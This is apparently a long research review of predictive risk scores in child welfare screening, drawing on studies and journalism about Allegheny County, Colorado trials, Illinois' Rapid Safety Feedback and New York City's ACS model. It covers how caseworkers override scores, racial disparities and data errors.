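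### What screeners did with wrong scores

Staff did respond to the tool. The county investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after August 2016, but it chose different ones. Among referrals whose correct score called for the mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The share fell among referrals with low and moderate scores.

But staff relied on more than the score. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The extra caution seems to have been justified. When caseworkers visited the families whose scores were too low, they opened a case for more than half, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. Among referrals that should have carried the flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw,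 even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners may not have noticed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the screen had listed the model's inputs. Staff did have the phone call and the county's data warehouse, which still held the correct history. A screener could see three earlier referrals there while the model counted none.

The results are less reassuring for scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals that displayed a mandatory flag and 57 percent of those that displayed it by mistake, so they resisted some of the false flags. But when Fogliato and colleagues compared the wrongly flagged referrals with similar ones that had no flag, they found that staff investigated the flagged ones more often and that those investigations were less likely to lead to services. This hint of automation bias appeared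 at the only point where staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool. However, with only 41 wrongly flagged referrals, neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

The missing flags also complicate the earlier evidence about defaults. In 2019–20, investigations rose sharply only where the software set the default decision to "screen in". But in 2016–17, they rose among the highest-risk families even though most of those families had no flag on the screen. Fogliato and colleagues note that the scores displayed for most of these families were still fairly high, and suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general.

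### What small errors leave open

A family that is shown a score of 15 when it should be 18 still looks risky, so a screener who investigates has overcome only a small error. Large errors were too rare in these data to show how staff would usually handle them. If a family with a long history scored 2, staff might notice the mistake more easily than they would with a mistaken 15, or they might trust the score and close the file.

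The fault was also easy to work around because it corrupted only the model's copy of the records. An error in the data warehouse itself, such as another man's arrest on a father's record, would have been harder to work around because both the model and the screener would have relied on it.

The fault also depended partly on the features of the case, so it was not random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than others with the same correct score, which would explain some of the extra investigations without any skill on the screeners' part. The evidence shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it can't show exactly how good their overrides were.

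The good results on underestimated risk come from 2016–17, when staff could ignore a low score without anyone's permission. Under the county's later low-risk protocol, a score that was too low could set the decision to "screen out".

### Race: the algorithm alone and the algorithm with staff

Overrides also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated what would have happened if the first version of the tool had made every decision, with referrals scoring 15 or more investigated and the rest closed. Among children in referrals that staff were free to close, the county would have investigated 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 points. Staff using the tool investigated 62 and 53 percent, a gap of 9 points.

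In April 2022 the county told the researchers that some of their data were unsuitable. The records of some children had errors in the identity number, for instance, and a better marker existed for families with open cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated every calculation with new data from the county:

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
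|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The algorithm alone, same period (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up in the new data, but a second one, that the algorithm alone was more accurate than staff, did not. In the original data, the algorithm alone made the "accurate" decision for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent, judged by later removals and repeat reports. In the new data, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues now say their analyses can't show which is more accurate.

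The algorithm's racial gap in investigations depends on the cut-off score. Cheng and colleagues found a larger gap for the algorithm alone than for staff at every cut-off they tried from 10 upwards, but a cut-off of 15 produced one of the largest gaps. In the new data, that cut-off would have led to the investigation of 58 percent of children, while staff investigated about 47 percent of the Black and white children. Fogliato and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the algorithm select only as many referrals as staff investigated. It would have selected 66 percent of referrals with a Black child and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. The gap in staff's actual decisions was 9 points, so staff still narrowed the algorithm's gap, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

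### Why staff disagreed with the score

Cheng and colleagues visited the hotline in July 2021 to ask staff how this had happened. They watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. By then the county was using the second version of the tool, so the interviews are only indirect evidence about decisions in 2016–18.

Most of the workers described no plan to reduce racial gaps, and one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The workers said they looked at the whole referral and treated the score as one more piece of information. In one case, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect. The score was only 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined drugs, young children, earlier truancy and bad dental problems. One or two of these would not have been enough. In another case, the score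 was 20, but the screener wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody.

Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long record with public agencies, and too low if they used private doctors and therapists. Black families in the county have more contact with these agencies on average, so a screener who corrected for this would narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Five screeners did consider race. They did not want to base decisions on it, but they believed people report Black families too readily and took this into account. One described a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never reported the family.

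These explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not test whether each correction was right. A smaller gap is an improvement only if staff were closing referrals that did not need an investigation, and the comparison of screening rates cannot show whether they were.

### Two comparisons that seem to conflict

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced racial gaps, while Cheng and colleagues found that staff reduced the racial gap the tool would have produced alone. Both findings can be true because the studies use different baselines. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare decisions made with the tool to earlier decisions made without it, which is the comparison a county needs when deciding whether to adopt a score. Cheng and colleagues compare decisions made with the tool to those the algorithm would have made without staff, which matters to a county tempted to automate.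 Rittenhouse and colleagues call the second comparison "purely theoretical", since nobody designed the tool to work without people. It is still a useful warning, because making the score's recommendation the default is a step towards automation.

An algorithm can narrow the racial gap in staff decisions even if following it alone would produce a wide gap. Part of the gap arises because Black families have higher scores on average, and part because staff treat Black families differently from others with the same score. If the algorithm decided alone, the different treatment would disappear, but the difference in scores would have its full effect. Staff reduce that effect when they weigh the score against other information, and the score may also make them more consistent with one another.

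Studies differ on whether the gap fell after 2016. It barely changes in the table above, and Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change up to December 2017. Cheng and colleagues saw a fall of about two points in their original data but did not attribute it to the tool, because other policies had changed too. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger reduction in records that go back to 2010 and also cover the tool's second version. A field experiment at another agency also suggests that a score can help. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children.

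### What a useful override needs

An override improves on the score only when the worker has information that the model lacks. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on the same visits to the hotline and describes several such cases. One family's score seemed to be high because of the father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another family had a low score, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative staying with them, and the model had no record of the relative's stay. Screeners also recognised "retaliation reports", in which separated parents keep reporting each other and each call adds to the family's history.

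Finding and checking such facts takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that being able to inspect the original records probably helped staff compensate for the fault, and they cite earlier research in which people under time pressure relied more on automated advice. During the visits, two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half, or one every six or seven minutes. That may be enough time when a screener has already researched the family and colleagues are nearby, as they were in Allegheny. A supervisor with less information and nobody to ask would find it harder to justify overriding the score.

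Workers also need to know what the score predicts and what goes into it. In Allegheny, most knew little about this even after years of using the tool daily. The county publishes technical documents, but it told staff little about the model so that they would not adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Staff experimented instead, betting on what a score would be or running the tool with and without a family member to see what changed.

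Many of the screeners' guesses about how the score worked were right, but some were not. Several believed that each extra person on a report raised the score, when a larger number of children lowered it. Some still thought that welfare records counted, although the developers had removed them in 2018. A screener who marks a score down because of those records is adjusting for data that the model no longer uses.

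Knowing what the score predicts is just as important. The second version estimates the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years, while screeners mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Some thought the longer view was useful in principle but did not know how to combine it with the immediate facts. Others thought it was irrelevant to their job. When one of these screeners closes a referral with a high score, they may accept the forecast but base the decision on the child's immediate safety.

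Finally, staff must be able to disagree with the score without repercussions. The developers hoped having to justify an override in writing would make people stop and think, but some supervisors saw it as pointless extra work. An analytics team also discussed override rates at monthly meetings. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but they sensed that in some months they had gone over one. Some admitted that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement, and one explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Several had stopped sending comments about odd scores because the replies only gave reasons why the score was right.

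An agency has good reason to monitor overrides, since it could not otherwise find the bad ones. But in Allegheny, staff experienced the monitoring as a count of how often they disagreed with the score. They would feel less pressure to agree if the agency instead reviewed what happened to the children in a sample of cases, including some where staff had followed the score.

Thea Snow, who invented the social worker Molly, found similar patterns in interviews with 13 practitioners at four anonymous sites in Britain and the United States. *From satisficing to artificing* (Snow, 2021) uses "artificing" to mean combining a tool's output with one's own judgement. Nine practitioners did this, five ignored the tool and one deferred to it, with some in more than one group. Five of the 13 were not yet using their tool and described only what they expected to do.

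The people who combined the tool with their own judgement usually understood it, saw its value and accepted that human judgement has limits. Having a chance to improve the tool also helped. At one site, where the data were often out of date, a worker whose complaints went nowhere ignored the tool, while another who had joined a pilot project to fix the data kept using it. A less healthy reason for using the tool was that it confirmed what people already thought. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias. Some said they would treat a low-risk child more cautiously if a similar case had gone wrong the week before. So even under all the right conditions, some overrides will be mistakes.

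The one practitioner who deferred to the tool would have investigated a child with five risk flags despite knowing the child and having no concerns. Snow suspected that this came from caution more than faith in the tool, and found nobody who would close a worrying case because of a low score. The false flags in Allegheny also hint that staff may find it easier to reject a low score than a high one.

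Staff may also be overriding the tool less often. In its first 17 months they closed about a third of the referrals that displayed a mandatory flag, while in 2019–20 they did so for 18 percent of children under the high-risk protocol. The first figure counts referrals and the second counts children, and better scores could explain some of the drop. But workers told Kawakami and colleagues in 2021 that they disagreed with the tool less than before, partly because they had given up on changing it.

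Many of the screeners who coped with the fault in 2016–17 had learned to read family records before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. By July 2021, four of the nine screeners interviewed had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of experience among hotline workers, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve the knowledge of how to work without a score when they introduce an algorithm.

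## Studies of workers with and without a risk score

The fault in Allegheny showed how staff handle a wrong score. To measure how much a correct score changes decisions, researchers need to know what the same staff would have decided without it. Three studies of counties in the western United States address this question. One county hid the score for randomly chosen families, another could display it only in the morning, and a third recorded its meetings so that researchers could transcribe them.

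### A measure of influence

The basic measure is a subtraction between two groups of similar referrals at the same agency:

influence of a score = share investigated when staff can see the score − share investigated when they cannot

If staff investigate 30 of 100 families without the score and 36 of 100 similar families with it, the score raises the share investigated by six percentage points. Researchers can also calculate this difference separately for high-scoring and low-scoring families, or compare a later outcome, such as injuries, instead of the share investigated.

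A model's accuracy does not show how much its score changes workers' decisions. Developers test accuracy on old records, so the result would be the same if every worker ignored the score. The second version of Allegheny's tool and the models in the first two studies below all have an area under the curve of about 76 percent. Yet investigations of the highest-risk families rose sharply in Allegheny once the software made investigation the default, and did not rise in the Colorado trial described next.

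But the measure can miss changes in which families are investigated. Suppose a team with the score also investigates 30 families in 100, but leaves out eight it would otherwise have visited and visits eight others instead. The measured influence is zero because the share investigated is the same, even though the score changed whether 16 families were investigated. To detect such swaps, researchers have to look at which families the team chose and what happened to the children.

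Researchers can compare referrals by whether the score was available or by whether staff opened it, and this choice also affects the results. Staff may open the score more often for difficult cases, so differences due to the difficulty of the cases would look like effects of the score. Comparing by availability avoids this problem but makes the score's effect look smaller if many workers never open it.

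### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* reports a trial that Grimon and Mills designed and that ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 2020 to March 2022. Three or four teams of about six people met each weekday morning and investigated about 30 percent of the referrals they reviewed. The first time someone reported a household during the trial, a random draw determined whether teams could see its scores. The household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Without that rule, families with many reports would have had more chances to enter the group with scores, and the two groups would have become less alike.

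The trial covered 4,681 children. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, mostly from past child protection records that workers could also look up. It did not use the current allegation. Managers encouraged teams to consult the score but did not penalise those who didn't, and no score set a default decision. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could see it.

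The score had almost no influence on which families teams investigated. Teams investigated about the same share of families with and without it, and seeing the score did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring ones. In both groups, teams were about as likely to investigate a family with a score of 20 as one with a score of 5. The current allegation often matters more than the family's history, and the agency had already investigated many of the high-scoring families recently, which makes this result less surprising.

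Hospital records still differed between the two groups of children. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, urgent admissions and exposure to drugs or alcohol, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see, about a ninth of the gap between children whom the agency removed during the trial and those it did not. Injury admissions were 21 percent lower when teams could see the scores, at 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, though the paper's January 2025 abstract gives 29 percent. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index was also lower, at 0.6 percent compared with 1.5 percent.

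These results are promising but fragile. The fall in the index is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the fall in injuries narrowly misses it. Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not how to combine them, and they had not planned to examine the worst 1 percent. Visits for which a doctor recorded maltreatment were too rare to show a reliable change. The trial also found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals, although it was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals.

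For 11 percent of the children in the group with scores, the team tried to open the score and could not. These children fared about the same as those in the group without scores, which supports the findings, since we would expect this if seeing the score caused the improvement. However, the trial was part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan's centre built the tool and supplied the scores and the random assignments.

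### How the score could help without raising investigations

Grimon and Mills argue that the teams made better choices about which families to investigate. Their main test compares children whose referrals the teams closed without an investigation. The random draw made the two groups alike at the start, so if these children come to less harm in one group, the teams in that group have probably done better at identifying families who were safe to leave alone.

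Among closed referrals, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, though this result was significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the other group. The agency did not give investigators the score, so the score is unlikely to have made them search harder. Together, these results suggest that teams with the score sent investigators to some families in greater need in place of others, a change that the basic measure misses.

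Grimon and Mills suggest that the score frees up the team's attention by reducing a family history that can fill many pages to one number, which leaves more time for the new report. When teams could see the score, their notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody. Words that placed events in time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", also became about four points more common. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

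This account is plausible, but word counts are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history.

The trial's findings on race are promising but based on few children. When teams did not see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. When they saw it, they investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all Black children, the investigation rate fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

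Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, by 50 to 80 percent, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

### A score shown only in the morning

The western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied introduced its risk score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in its case management system, screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, which gave the researchers an unplanned comparison. They collected 129,479 records, each covering one child in one referral, from October 2020 to September 2023.

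The main analyses use far fewer records. The table below shows the sum of the paper's coefficients for each risk group, taken from the versions with the fullest set of controls.

| Predicted risk | Change in share screened in when the score was available (22,792 records) | Change when the team used the score (6,845 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Low | −4.0 points | −9.1 points |
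| Medium | −2.2 points | −8.6 points |
| High | +4.8 points | −4.2 points |
| Very high | +1.6 points | −1.7 points |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced screening in for low-risk families and had no effect for high-risk ones. Both columns show a fall for low-risk families, though the estimates are imprecise. The evidence on high-risk families is less clear. When the score was available, the change for the "high" group was 8.5 points more positive than for the "very low" group, a statistically significant difference. This fits poorly with the conclusion that the score affected only lower-risk families.

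The morning and afternoon sessions also differed in ways unrelated to the score. Schools, hospitals and the police tend to report at different times of day, so the teams saw a different mix of cases in each session. After the launch, teams screened in 48 percent of referrals in the morning and 37 percent in the afternoon. Simply subtracting one rate from the other would suggest that the score raised the rate by 11 percentage points, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

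The usual remedy is a "difference-in-differences" design, which would compare the gap between morning and afternoon before the launch with the gap afterwards. The paper's abstract describes this design, but Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge in their limitations that they could not use it, because the county's timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. They instead adjust for supervisors, dates and the features of each referral. The table is therefore much weaker evidence than the Colorado trial, even though it covers more records.

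Their finding that the score shifted some lower-risk families from formal investigation to the milder alternative is also uncertain. For low-risk families, use of the score was associated with a 16-point fall in formal investigations before they added controls, but only a one-point fall with all the controls. The paper's results on later reports conflict. In one analysis, families were less likely to have another report within two years if the team had used the score, and in another they were more likely.

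In a separate test, Haim and Vaithianathan studied the colour shown on screen with each risk score. They compared families just above and just below each change of colour. Most changes made no difference, but when the colour went from orange to red, teams screened in more families and sent more of them to formal investigation. Families on either side of that change had almost the same predicted risk, so the colour itself seems to have affected the decision.

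The score's effects appeared mainly in the first months and then faded, although no table in the paper shows by how much. Teams recorded using the score more often over the same period, so they had not stopped opening it. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers had either learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it. The model may also have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Hiding the score would now make little difference if workers have learned from it, because they have improved. If they disregard it, the agency is maintaining a tool that does not affect their decisions.

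### What caseworkers said when they saw the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts to study what workers said about a risk score, which statistics cannot show. The transcripts come from 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 referrals soon after the county introduced the score. Only some teams, chosen at random, could see it. The county told those teams to discuss the referral and reach an initial view before opening the score.

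Teams spent about 12 minutes on a referral. If the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. They usually ignored scores near the middle of the scale. One caseworker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another described middling scores as useless. The team had to decide whether to screen the referral in or out, and a 12 did not seem to support either choice.

But the chance of removal can be low even for a middling score. The screen also displayed that chance for each score, and in Douglas County it was below 5 percent for every score under 9 and only 35 percent for the highest score, 20. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a 15 meant a 14 percent chance. Workers in both counties seem to have talked only about the 1-to-20 score. A caseworker who read a 12 as "neutral" was missing information that the tool provided.

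Teams talked longest when a score surprised them. Caseworkers tried to explain what was wrong with the score and seldom reconsidered their own view. Some thought the score weighted the past too heavily. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the old concerns. Others suspected that a single factor, such as alcohol, had raised the score, even though the parents in the report had been sober for two weeks. Caseworkers also pointed to facts missing from the model. In one case, the current concern was a new step-parent, but they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight.

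Several of these objections were sound. The model left out the current report, so the score could not reflect a child's new injury. Other objections rested on guesses, such as caseworkers' expectation that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the model did not use those records. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials and did not know which records went into the score.

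Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse because key facts were missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team changed its mind. In the other, a new report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral. A score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable with closing the new report, so the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral.

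Both changes were towards more intervention. A wider randomised trial in the same county, which Eiermann and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern. Teams that could see the score screened in slightly more high-risk families and did not close more low-risk cases. Haim and Vaithianathan concluded roughly the reverse about their county. The two tools are very similar, so the difference may come from local rules and habits, or from the weaknesses of the morning comparison.

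The transcripts come from one county when its tool was new, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. This may have led them to defend their own judgement more openly than usual, or to follow the procedure more carefully.

### How a score that changes few minds could still change outcomes

Eiermann and colleagues also checked whether teams screened in more families as scores rose, and found no significant relationship. They treat this as confirmation that the score rarely changed decisions. That inference is risky, because investigations in the Colorado trial were unrelated to the score in both groups, yet the teams who could see the score still seem to have chosen different families from the teams who could not.

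When the team saw the score may explain part of the contrast. In Douglas County, the team had already stated a view when it opened the score, so the score could change the outcome only if people reversed themselves in front of their colleagues. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, someone read the allegation aloud and a worker then read out the scores before the discussion began. A high score could lead someone to ask who had custody or whether the problem was new. The team might then reach a different decision without anyone changing their mind, and a transcript would not show what they would have decided otherwise. Nobody has tested the two procedures against each other, but a county could easily do so.

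A few changed decisions could also have a large effect, because serious harm is concentrated in a small number of children. The fall in the worst 1 percent of the harm index amounts to about 20 of the more than 2,000 children in the group with scores. A score that affected only one decision in a hundred could in principle produce that fall, if those decisions concerned the children in most danger.

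This result depends on 20 children, so chance could account for much of it, and no other trial has yet reproduced the fall in hospital visits. An advisory score can probably help a team choose better, and counting reversals in a meeting probably underestimates how often it does. The size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Whether weak influence is a safeguard

If workers rely mainly on their own judgement, a faulty score can do only limited damage. The law also sometimes requires workers to depart from the score. In Colorado, as Grimon and Mills explain, an agency cannot investigate a family because of a high score alone, and it must investigate certain allegations however low the score is.

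But workers who ignore every unwelcome score also lose the benefit of the correct ones. Allegheny's screeners had some success in telling correct scores from wrong ones. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score it agreed with, even though caseworkers' objections to surprising scores applied just as much to the others. Suppose a team wrongly decides to close a report about an injured child whose family has no history. The score will be low because the model has no data on the injury, and the team will take it as support rather than question it, so the team's scepticism won't help the child.

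A tool that workers ignore still costs money. The tool in the Colorado trial cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. An agency must also process the records of thousands of families to compute the scores, which is hard to justify if the scores make no difference.

Haim and Vaithianathan say agencies face a dilemma, because a tool that workers are free to ignore may prove superfluous, and the alternative is to enforce it through a policy or rule. They suggest that agencies could screen in every high-risk referral unless the team gives reasons for closing it. This would turn an advisory score into a default that teams can override, much like Allegheny's high-risk protocol. In support, they point out that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. This comparison is not quite fair to the teams, because a screening decision is a response to an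 allegation and isn't meant to predict removal.

The Colorado trial offers more direct evidence on the proposal, because a default would mainly affect high-scoring children whose referrals teams now close, and the trial shows how those children fare. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals teams closed without seeing the score, the harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see the score, it was 0.1 above. Grimon and Mills conclude that a default would have added little in their county, because workers using the score at their own discretion had already found most of the children a default was meant to catch. The estimate is imprecise, but the reasoning suggests that a default would help most where staff overlook endangered children despite having the score, and would mostly add needless investigations where they already use the score well.

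Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had ignored workers' judgement and investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have been no better off than they were when workers used the score. The agency would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score.

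An advisory score can have more influence at a later stage. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which investigations need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the trial found no sign of wider racial gaps. Some of that fall may reflect the extra placements, since children in foster care no longer live with the parents who were reported. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) found a much smaller fall, of about 1 percent in confirmed maltreatment, across 121 counties that adopted scores during investigations.

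A score that has little influence on decisions one year may have more later. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* compared hotline workers who had made screening decisions before their agency introduced a score with less experienced colleagues. The less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely. The senior workers were far more likely to call for an investigation, even when the score and other features of the case were the same. As senior staff leave, a score could therefore gain influence without any change in the rules or the software. An agency could check for this by hiding the score for a random share of referrals every few years and repeating the comparison between decisions made with and without it.

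## Illinois and New York City: scores that send a case for a second review

The supervisors in Northampton County used a score to choose which open investigations to watch more closely. Illinois and New York City built programmes on the same idea. After the agency has decided to investigate and a caseworker has started visiting the family, senior staff use a score to select a small share of cases for a second review. They can then tell the caseworker what else to do.

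An experienced reviewer may notice an old injury or an unanswered question that a busy caseworker missed. No agency can review every case twice, so someone has to choose which cases get a second review, with or without a model.

### How Rapid Safety Feedback worked

Eckerd, a non-profit that ran child welfare services in Hillsborough County, Florida, developed Rapid Safety Feedback there. Lindert (2016), testifying to Congress about the organisation's work, credited it with ending a pattern of child homicides in the county. Such deaths are so rare in a single county that a cluster of them can also end by chance. But a national commission on child abuse deaths featured the approach in its 2016 report, and Eckerd, then called Eckerd Kids, was soon adapting it for Alaska, Connecticut, Illinois, Maine and Oklahoma.

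A statistical model picks out high-risk cases while the investigation is still open. A quality reviewer then reads the file, judges how well the caseworker is investigating, and coaches the caseworker. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Rapid Safety Feedback & Secondary Case Review Instrument* lists the points for reviewers to check in cases of children under four, including whether the investigator looked into earlier reports and criminal history and properly assessed any present danger.

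### Illinois: thousands of children at "90 percent"

In Illinois, Eckerd and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology, mined the files of the Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS). They gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100 for the risk of death or severe injury in the next two years, according to the Associated Press (2017).

Most of the public figures come from one investigation, which David Jackson and Gary Marx published in the Chicago Tribune in December 2017. According to The Chronicle of Social Change, they found that the program had given 4,100 children a "90 percent or greater probability of death or injury", and that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. Gizmodo reported that 369 of those children were given a probability of 100 percent. Several children who died had received no high-risk rating from the program. Two of them,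 Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, were under two years old, and the agency had investigated reports about each of them several times.

Taken literally, the scores meant that at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would die or suffer severe injury within two years. Eckerd Connects, as the organisation was later called, replied that a score instead showed how closely a child's case matched past cases that had ended in death or severe harm. Eckerd said it had corrected the wording on the Illinois computer portal, which it called confusing.

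Suppose that nearly every child who died in the past was under two, had been reported repeatedly and lived with a parent who used drugs. A child today with all three features would match that pattern almost perfectly, yet most such children survive. A high match score can be a good reason to read a file again, but it is far too high as a probability of death, and a caseworker who believed it would have had reason to seek the child's removal at once.

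Eckerd also pointed out that 4,100 was less than 3 percent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed over two years. A specialist team could probably have handled that number, about 170 a month. Eckerd recommended that only experienced staff trained on the model use the scores, not frontline caseworkers. The alarm in Illinois suggests that the agency did not follow this advice, or that the alerts reached caseworkers in some other way.

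### Why Illinois stopped

Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reported that DCFS director Beverly Walker ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". It did not help that a previous director, George Sheldon, had awarded the contract without competitive bidding. He had resigned that June amid controversy over contracts for former associates.

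Two missed deaths are weak evidence that a model ranks children badly, because even a good model that flags fewer than 3 percent of cases will miss many of the children who come to harm. Judging the model requires knowing what share of all the deaths and severe injuries occurred among the children it rated highest. Walker's remarks and Eckerd's reply don't include that figure.

The records are a more serious problem. The Tribune found data-entry errors in two of the missed cases. It also found that the program did not link investigations of a child to those of siblings or of other adults in the same home. A baby whose older brother had been hurt could therefore appear to come from a family with no history. Eckerd blamed the state's data, said DCFS had acknowledged multiple errors in it, and argued that accurate information would have changed the results. That may be true, but the model had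 to use the records Illinois had.

Faulty records are especially harmful when a score determines which cases get a second review. Allegheny's screeners considered every referral themselves, so they could notice when a low score did not fit the facts. In Illinois, a child with a mistakenly low score stayed under ordinary supervision, and no reviewer had a reason to open the file.

After dropping the tool, DCFS set out to change how it indexed and linked investigations. It also considered seeking a change in the law to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Longer records might improve a future model, but they would also leave falsely accused families with a history that counts against them.

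### New York City: 200 to 300 cases a month

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built its own model and began using it in 2018. Much of what the public knows about the model comes from The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which drew on an internal technical audit its reporters obtained through a public records request.

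The model estimates the chance that a child will be severely harmed. Its developers trained it on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in such harm, and it uses 279 variables. Some concern earlier contact with ACS, such as injuries that caseworkers found, and the number and length of calls about a child. Others are the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the family's borough and community district. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) also lists whether the parent was abused as a child, the state of the home and the family's "financial resource management". Race is not an input, but according to the audit, geography and other variables may partly stand in for it.

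ACS opens tens of thousands of investigations a year but has enough senior staff to review only 200 or 300 cases a month. The cut-off score therefore depends heavily on staffing. If ACS hired more reviewers, it would review families who now score below the cut-off, even if their circumstances had not changed.

When a family scores above the line, a senior specialist reviews the case and may call the investigators to an "action meeting" and direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped. ACS told The Markup that these can include interviews with relatives and other people who know the family, referrals to services, and consultations with clinical experts or the agency's family court lawyers. The reviewer does not write to or visit the family, so to the parents this looks like a more thorough investigation. A caseworker who would have closed the file on the six-year-old's bruise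 might instead ring the child's teacher and an aunt.

The audit acknowledges that the model's predictions about the hundreds of cases it selects "are more likely to be incorrect than correct", meaning that most of these families would not have gone on to harm a child severely. This is hard to avoid when the outcome is so rare. But the audit also found that the model predicted past cases of severe harm better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether the child was under one or a caretaker had abused drugs or alcohol. That is an argument for using the model if ACS is going to review only a few hundred cases a month anyway.

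### The dispute over New York's model

Critics object mainly to the data. ACS receives reports about Black families at seven times the rate for white families, and calls to the agency affect a family's score. Jasmine Mitchell, a mother in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her twice and judged both cases unfounded. She blamed the first on an ex-boyfriend and the second on a disgruntled business partner. If someone reports her again, those earlier cases could affect her new score.

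The audit supports part of this criticism. According to the audit, the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases". Defector reports that it also found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which ACS attributes partly to bias and partly to genuine differences. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman said that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias. She added that the agency mixes current with older data and checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. Similar performance would be reassuring, but it would not remove bias in the recorded outcomes that ACS uses to measure it.

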